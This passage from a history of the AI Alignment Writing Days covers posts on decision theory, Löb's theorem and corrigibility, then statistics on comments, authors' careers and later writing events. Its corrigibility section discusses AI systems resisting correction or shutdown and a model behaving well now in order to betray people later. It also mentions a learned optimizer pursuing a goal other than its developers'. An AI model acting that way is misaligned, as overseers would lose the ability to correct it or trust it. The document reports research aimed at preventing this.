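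All of Demski's examples depend on a safeguard called the chicken rule, which makes an agent immediately do anything it has proved it will not do. The rule addresses another problem with proofs, in which an agent that can take either $5 or $10 may take the $5 because it has proved that taking the $10 would pay badly. The proof is valid only because the agent does not take the $10, since in logic anything follows from a false assumption. The chicken rule prevents this by keeping agents from knowing their own choices in advance, but it also creates the dumb reason for acting that the troll punishes. Dropping the rule would bring back the problem with the $5 and $10, which is much more common.

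One commenter thought the agent was sane, because it would cross only after proving itself consistent, and only an inconsistent system can do that. Demski replied with the example of a chess player who can force checkmate in four moves by sacrificing the queen, but who reasons that only bad players put their queen in danger and that a bad player would bungle the rest. He argued that rejecting the sacrifice for this reason would be absurd. He conceded that the agent that relies on proof might be reasoning sensibly, but he did not concede this for the agent that weighs probabilities. That agent is the stronger example because it could have accepted a small risk.

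Armstrong also objected that the argument fails if the agent crosses by default when it finds no useful proof. Demski answered that one could change the troll to match. This preserves the paradox but makes the troll look more like an opponent designed to defeat one particular program.

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, from April 2021, Demski sketched a solution. When an agent imagines taking an action, it should expect the same result as if it had learned that it took the action, because otherwise someone could offer it bets that it is sure to lose. But it should not calculate the first expectation from the second. The agent could then cross even after proving that crossing is bad, so the second step of the argument fails and Löb's theorem no longer applies. Demski had not yet worked out how to build such an agent.

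Löb's theorem can also help agents cooperate. A reader of *Troll Bridge* hoped that an agent with a limited search for proofs would escape the argument, and Demski referred the reader to a bounded version of the theorem by Andrew Critch. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) applies that version to two copies of a program that cooperates if it finds a short enough proof that its opponent will cooperate. If the length limit is high enough, both copies find a proof and cooperate, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's.

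### Corrigibility that an overseer can check

A corrigible AI system lets people correct it or switch it off. Hubinger, who posts as evhub, wrote *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* (evhub, 2019) in response to Christiano's proposal for avoiding rare but catastrophic failures. Christiano wanted developers to search for inputs that would make a model behave unacceptably and then train it not to behave that way. To do this, they need to decide what counts as acceptable.

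Christiano had set two conditions. People should be able to be happy with any model that always behaves acceptably and performs well on average, and requiring acceptable behaviour should not make a hard task much harder. Hubinger added that an overseer with AI assistance should be able to verify without too much difficulty that a model is acceptable, and that training should be able to find such a model. Christiano's second condition is about how easily a model can choose an acceptable action, whereas Hubinger's are about how easily developers can get an acceptable model and know that they have it. Pace's roundup had the two the wrong way round until Hubinger corrected it.

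The word "mechanistic" is in the title because a model's internal workings are easier to verify than its behaviour. An overseer would have to test every possible input to be sure of the behaviour, but can check an internal property just by looking inside the model, much as Filan had hoped to do with neural networks the year before.

Hubinger considered two kinds of corrigibility. An agent with act-based corrigibility, Christiano's idea, respects people's short-term preferences, including their preferences about how to modify it. Since people want the agent to become more corrigible, one that starts out close enough to corrigible should make itself more so. Hubinger suggested that such an agent would need to trust people's beliefs about their own preferences more than its own beliefs about those preferences. He thought training might produce this humility fairly easily, because humility also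 helps agents correct their biases.

An agent with indifference corrigibility does not care whether people modify it or switch it off. Hubinger pictured this as a barrier in the agent's planning. Many agents already have a similar barrier, since they update their beliefs to fit the world but do not change the world to fit their beliefs. An overseer might be able to find such a barrier by inspection. However, an indifferent agent could produce a plan that is not itself indifferent, so the overseer would also have to check that the agent puts the same barrier into its plans. Hubinger wanted to use such barriers to make a model myopic, meaning that it thinks only about the question in front of it and so gains nothing by behaving well now in order to betray people later.

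Wei Dai asked what short-term preferences were. Someone might want to stay in control but lose it to a persuasive argument without noticing, and an AI limited to its user's understanding of power and resources might lose out to others that understood them better. Hubinger replied that he had no definition of act-based corrigibility that satisfied him, which leaves an overseer with nothing exact to verify.

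Myopia also had critics. The user TurnTrout thought it would reduce a model's ability more than a penalty for gaining power would. Hubinger answered that this depends on the task, and that myopia helps when a model learns to imitate a person who can consult the model. Demski worried that a system that looked only one second ahead would still use up all the world's resources in the first half-second if that helped it in the second.

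By 2026 developers were training models to accept human oversight without having solved this problem. Davis (2026) describes a looser use of "corrigibility" to mean deference to human judgement, treated as a behaviour that developers hope to train rather than a formal property that would require a conceptual breakthrough.

### Agents, markets and a change of mind

In "Does Agent-like Behavior Imply Agent-like Architecture?", Garrabrant asks whether a system that acts as if it pursues goals must contain something like goals and planning. A giant table that lists a good response to every situation seems to be a counterexample, though something would first have to produce the table. In 2025 Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave a partial answer by proving that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learnt a model of its environment. Their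 theorem does not show that the agent must also represent goals or search through plans.

Garrabrant and colleagues had built a logical inductor, a method for handling logical uncertainty, from a market in which simple programs bet on unproved mathematical statements. In "Markets are Universal for Logical Induction", Wentworth proved a converse: for any logical inductor, there is a market of traders that produces exactly the same prices.

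The user jaek began "Thoughts from a Two-Boxer" as a defence of causal decision theory, which tells people to judge an action only by what it causes. The standard test is Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put a large prize in a closed box only if it expected the player to leave a smaller, visible prize behind. Two-boxers take both, because their choice can no longer affect the closed box's contents. While writing, jaek realised that alignment researchers were asking a different question, how to program an agent whose choices others can predict, and ended by doubting that the post still had much purpose. Pace republished it in his second roundup as a good example of someone working this out independently.

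## What the writing days did for the Forum and for later writing events

### A busy afternoon on a growing site

In the four days before the first writing day, LessWrong received about four posts a day, according to the archive of GreaterWrong, an alternative interface to the site. The 28 posts of 10 July 2018 were therefore nearly a week's normal output. They appeared on a new Forum whose first users expected to write about one post and three comments a day in total.

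The Forum's activity soon exceeded that forecast. *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021), which the LessWrong team published shortly before the Forum's third birthday, reported a total of about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments, or nearly two posts and about eight comments a day. But the forecast covered only the 34 people who answered the survey, and by 2021 several hundred researchers had contributed.

Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) collected 2,138 posts from the Forum for *Understanding AI alignment research*. They found that the number of alignment articles on the Forum and the main preprint server had risen from under 20 a year in 2017 to over 400. Part of that rise comes from the Forum's creation in 2018, which gave researchers somewhere new to publish. Excluding the 2019 announcement, the two writing days supplied 54 Forum posts, about 2.5% of those Kirchner and colleagues collected.

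Neither source gives monthly figures, so it is hard to separate the effect of the first writing day from that of the official launch in October 2018. The launch probably had the larger effect, because its three introductory sequences were planned to supply 40 to 55 posts over six to eight weeks. The team was also still recommending all three sequences to newcomers in 2021, when its short reading list included nothing from either writing day.

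The writing days also didn't visibly enlarge the Forum's membership, even though attending the program could help a fellow get in. In 2021 the team still estimated that the Forum had 50 to 100 members, as it had at the launch. Most contributors must therefore have been non-members whose posts or comments somebody had promoted from LessWrong. In August 2021 the team made it easier for non-members to contribute by letting them submit work directly, with a decision within three days.

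### What the crowding cost

Readers in both years objected to so many posts appearing at once. In 2018, one suggested that the fellows write on the same day but publish over a longer period, so that each post would get more attention and each author more encouragement. Another found the volume very hard to digest.

A regular commenter wrote under the 2019 *Announcement* that, while trying to keep up, they kept switching between posts instead of concentrating on one, felt anxious about welcoming the newcomers well, and had to make an effort to comment at all. They expected worse comments as a result. The commenter thought the organisers should warn participants to expect much less response than usual, because the silence might discourage them from writing again.

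By 2019 the organisers could no longer say that the turnout had surprised them, so they relied on the argument that a delay would spoil the exercise for nervous authors. One reader proposed that everyone flip a coin to decide whether to publish that day or the next. That would still have meant about 17 posts a day, three times the normal number, and half the authors would have had to wait overnight, with time to worry about publishing.

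Some of the posts were spread out anyway. According to the timestamps in GreaterWrong's archive, at least four of the 2019 posts went up on 23 August. One was "Troll Bridge", which Demski published late that morning, California time. It drew more comments than any other post from either year.

Comment counts are a rough check on the complaint. The table uses the collection pages that Pace made for 2018 and 2019, as they stood in late 2025. For comparison, it also includes the 50 LessWrong posts that GreaterWrong lists for the ten days up to 7 July 2018. All the counts include comments from later years.

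| | Posts | Comments | Mean per post | Median | Posts with 20 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong, 27 June to 7 July 2018 | 50 | 591 | 11.8 | 5.5 | 11 |
| 2018 writing day | 28 | 203 | 7.3 | 5 | 2 |
| 2019 writing day, without the announcement | 32 | 426 | 13.3 | 7.5 | 7 |

The typical post from the 2018 writing day drew about as many comments as the typical LessWrong post of the previous fortnight, but the day lacked long discussions. This fits the complaint, because a long discussion needs several people to stay with one post. However, technical posts by unknown authors might have drawn few comments on any day, and the ordinary posts include four meetup notices that drew none, which lowers their median. In 2019 long discussions were as common as in the ordinary ten days of 2018, although LessWrong itself may have been busier by then. The counts therefore support the complaint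 only weakly, and mainly for the first year.

Readers divided their attention unevenly. The three most discussed posts drew 37% of the comments in 2018 and 38% in 2019. Two of the three in 2018 were by Demski and Garrabrant, who had little need for practice. Eight of the 28 posts from 2018 have two comments or fewer, which is little feedback for someone who came to learn what getting it is like.

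The Forum's pages show less discussion than LessWrong's. In the Forum version of Pace's 2019 collection, Wentworth's "Computational Model: Causal Diagrams with Symmetry" has 9 comments, against 29 on LessWrong, so anyone who read only the Forum missed about two thirds of that conversation.

The roundups that Pace had promised covered only nine of the posts. *AI Alignment Writing Day Roundup #1* covered four and *AI Alignment Writing Day Roundup #2* covered five. There seems to have been no third, though at that rate he would have needed seven or eight in all to cover the day's posts. He went in roughly chronological order, and all nine posts come from the first eleven in his collection. The two roundups left out the other 23, including the three that people discussed most.

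The roundups probably didn't help much. The nine posts have a median of 9 comments and the rest a median of 7, a difference that Pace's choice of posts could easily explain. Donald Hobson's post on representing logical proofs as walks around a graph still has no comments of its own, though a reader asked about it under the first roundup and Hobson answered there. The most active discussion in that thread was about Pace's misspelling of John Wentworth's name as "John Swentworth".

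### The authors afterwards

Some of the most productive writers in the field took part in a writing day. Kirchner and colleagues named six researchers with more than 60 articles each on the Forum or the preprint server, and three of them, Garrabrant, Demski and Wentworth, had published on a writing day. The study also sorted articles into five subjects by the similarity of their titles and abstracts. In the subject closest to agent foundations, the five most prolific authors included those three and the pseudonymous Diffractor, another writing-day author. Kokotajlo had written the most articles on AI governance, with 21. Hubinger had written the third most on systems such as language models, which turn an input into an output without acting in the world.

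The writing days deserve little credit for most of this. Garrabrant and Demski already worked at MIRI. Wentworth was publishing essays on LessWrong in June 2018, more than a year before the writing day he attended. CHAI (2018) lists Hubinger, Linda Linsefors and Alex Mennen among MIRI's participants at a workshop for research interns that August, so they had probably committed to the field before they wrote their posts. The program also chose its fellows from many applicants, partly for their promise as researchers. Many of them might have kept writing without a writing day, and there is no similar group to compare them with.

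The best evidence that the writing days had an effect is Kokotajlo's own account. He said that the 2019 day led him to write two good posts, although he finished one early the next morning, and that he would not have written them otherwise.

Several authors later took jobs at organisations that work on alignment or AI safety. Hubinger joined Anthropic, and Mikulik joined DeepMind. Hjalmar Wijk, who contributed a post on avoiding the word "agent" in 2019, went to METR, which tests what AI systems can do. Most participants left less of a public record. Only Garrabrant, Demski and Hubinger have posts in both collections, though few fellows would have attended twice. Kirchner and colleagues found that most researchers in the field had published fewer than five articles.

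The 2018 program may also have contributed to one of the field's best-known papers, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk, Vladimir Mikulik, Joar Skalse and Scott Garrabrant. The paper is about when a trained model will itself search for ways to achieve a goal, and what happens if that goal differs from the one its developers trained it on. All five authors posted on LessWrong on 10 July 2018, less than eleven months before the paper came out. Pace's collection includes posts by four of them but omits van Merwijk's, which is about alignment problems that economists could work on.

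An overlap this large is unlikely to be a coincidence, and the group very probably knew one another through the program. Two posts from the day were also close to the paper's subject. Mikulik's was about agents hidden inside short programs, and the one from the "anon1" account was about misaligned parts of classifiers. But this doesn't establish that the paper began at the program. Hubinger spent part of that summer at MIRI, where Garrabrant worked, so they had other chances to start it. Even if the collaboration began at the program, two weeks of living and talking together probably mattered more than one day of writing.

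### Writing days without the program

The program that MIRI advertised for 9 to 24 August 2019 appears to have been the last, although in March 2020 Kokotajlo still described the writing day as an annual part of the program. The pandemic could explain why there was no residential program in summer 2020, but not why none followed in later years.

By then Kokotajlo had started an online version called Blog Post Day. Participants met in a chat channel, encouraged one another and aimed to publish by midnight. He recommended it to people who, like him, were too scared or too lazy to write up their ideas. He thought a deadline would make mistakes forgivable, and that if many people published on the same day, a sloppy post would get little attention because everyone would be talking about the few very good ones.

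This turned the crowding that readers had complained about into an advantage. Publishing alongside many other people is less frightening, though each writer tends to get less feedback. The organisers of the writing days wanted their fellows to get over the fear of publishing and to get feedback as well, and the crowd helped only with the fear.

The first Blog Post Day took place on 29 February 2020. In *Blog Post Day Retrospective*, Kokotajlo (2020) reported that about 12 people had shown interest and about 8 had taken part, and he linked to five finished posts. The posts ranged from a guide to choosing a massage therapist to Filan's "An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment", in which Filan returned to the transparency proposal from his 2018 writing day. Participants chatted less than Kokotajlo had expected. They had meant to exchange drafts, but nobody had one ready until just before the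 deadline. One reader who had to miss the day said that just knowing about it had given them some motivation to write that week.

The second Blog Post Day, on 28 March, went less well. Six people wrote something, but only Pace finished on time and posted on LessWrong. Kokotajlo took two more days because he wanted comments from friends. Both had abandoned their planned posts and written something easier to finish. The other four published elsewhere or kept their drafts for later. Kokotajlo concluded that once a month was too often, and the third followed after a longer gap.

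These events were too small to draw strong conclusions from the numbers. Still, the participants at home held back finished or nearly finished work, which the organisers of the 2019 writing day had wanted to prevent. An online event can set the same deadline as a residential one, but it can't free participants from their other Saturday commitments.

The format worked better inside another residential-style program. Refine, an incubator for conceptual alignment research hosted by the AI company Conjecture (Bloom, *Refine*), held at least three blog post days in 2022. In *Refine's Second Blog Post Day*, the organiser Adam Shimi reported fewer posts than on the first, but thought that even the participants who published nothing had done interesting research while trying. The third took most of a week instead of a single day, since Shimi announced it on a Monday for the Friday. Refine used Kokotajlo's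 term "blog post day", which suggests but does not prove a connection.

Pace later organised Inkhaven, a far more demanding residency for bloggers. It ran through November 2025 at Lighthaven, a Berkeley conference centre that belongs to the organisation behind LessWrong. Residents had to publish at least 500 words every day or leave. Gwern, a writer who coached there, traced the residency in *2025 Inkhaven Writing Interview* (2025) to a pitch by Pace and his colleagues early that year for a retreat that would destroy procrastination and train people to write regularly. Gwern also mentioned plans for a second residency in April 2026.

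Pace organised both the 2019 roundups and Inkhaven, and both rest on the belief that people learn to publish by having to do it the same day. The summer program may have had some influence on Inkhaven, but Pace had also taken part in Blog Post Days and run a writing website for years, so the idea may have come from elsewhere.

After ten days all 41 residents were still there and had published more than 400 posts. About a fifth of the posts went up after 11 pm, and of the 35 residents who said whether they had anything in reserve for the next day, 24 did not. When people asked to publish every two or three days instead, Pace refused, arguing that an average typist can produce 500 words in 12.5 minutes. A reader objected that typing is not the same as writing, and at least one resident was unhappy with the quality of the work. Not all of the posts went on LessWrong, since the residents were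 bloggers with their own sites.

Pace had more trouble getting the residents to talk to one another and to the well-known writers he had invited. He set up a form for requesting comments on drafts, but 14 of the 41 residents had not used it. The blogger Scott Alexander was the most sought-after reader and was known to reply with a whole essay on a piece's structure and argument, yet he had received only 13 submissions. Pace tried to encourage the residents with a second lounge, which had a ball pit and was open only to those who had shown a draft to a visiting writer that week. The 2018 fellows and the participants in the first Blog Post Day had also given one another less feedback than their organisers had hoped. At all three events, the deadline got people to publish but left them little time to read each other's work.
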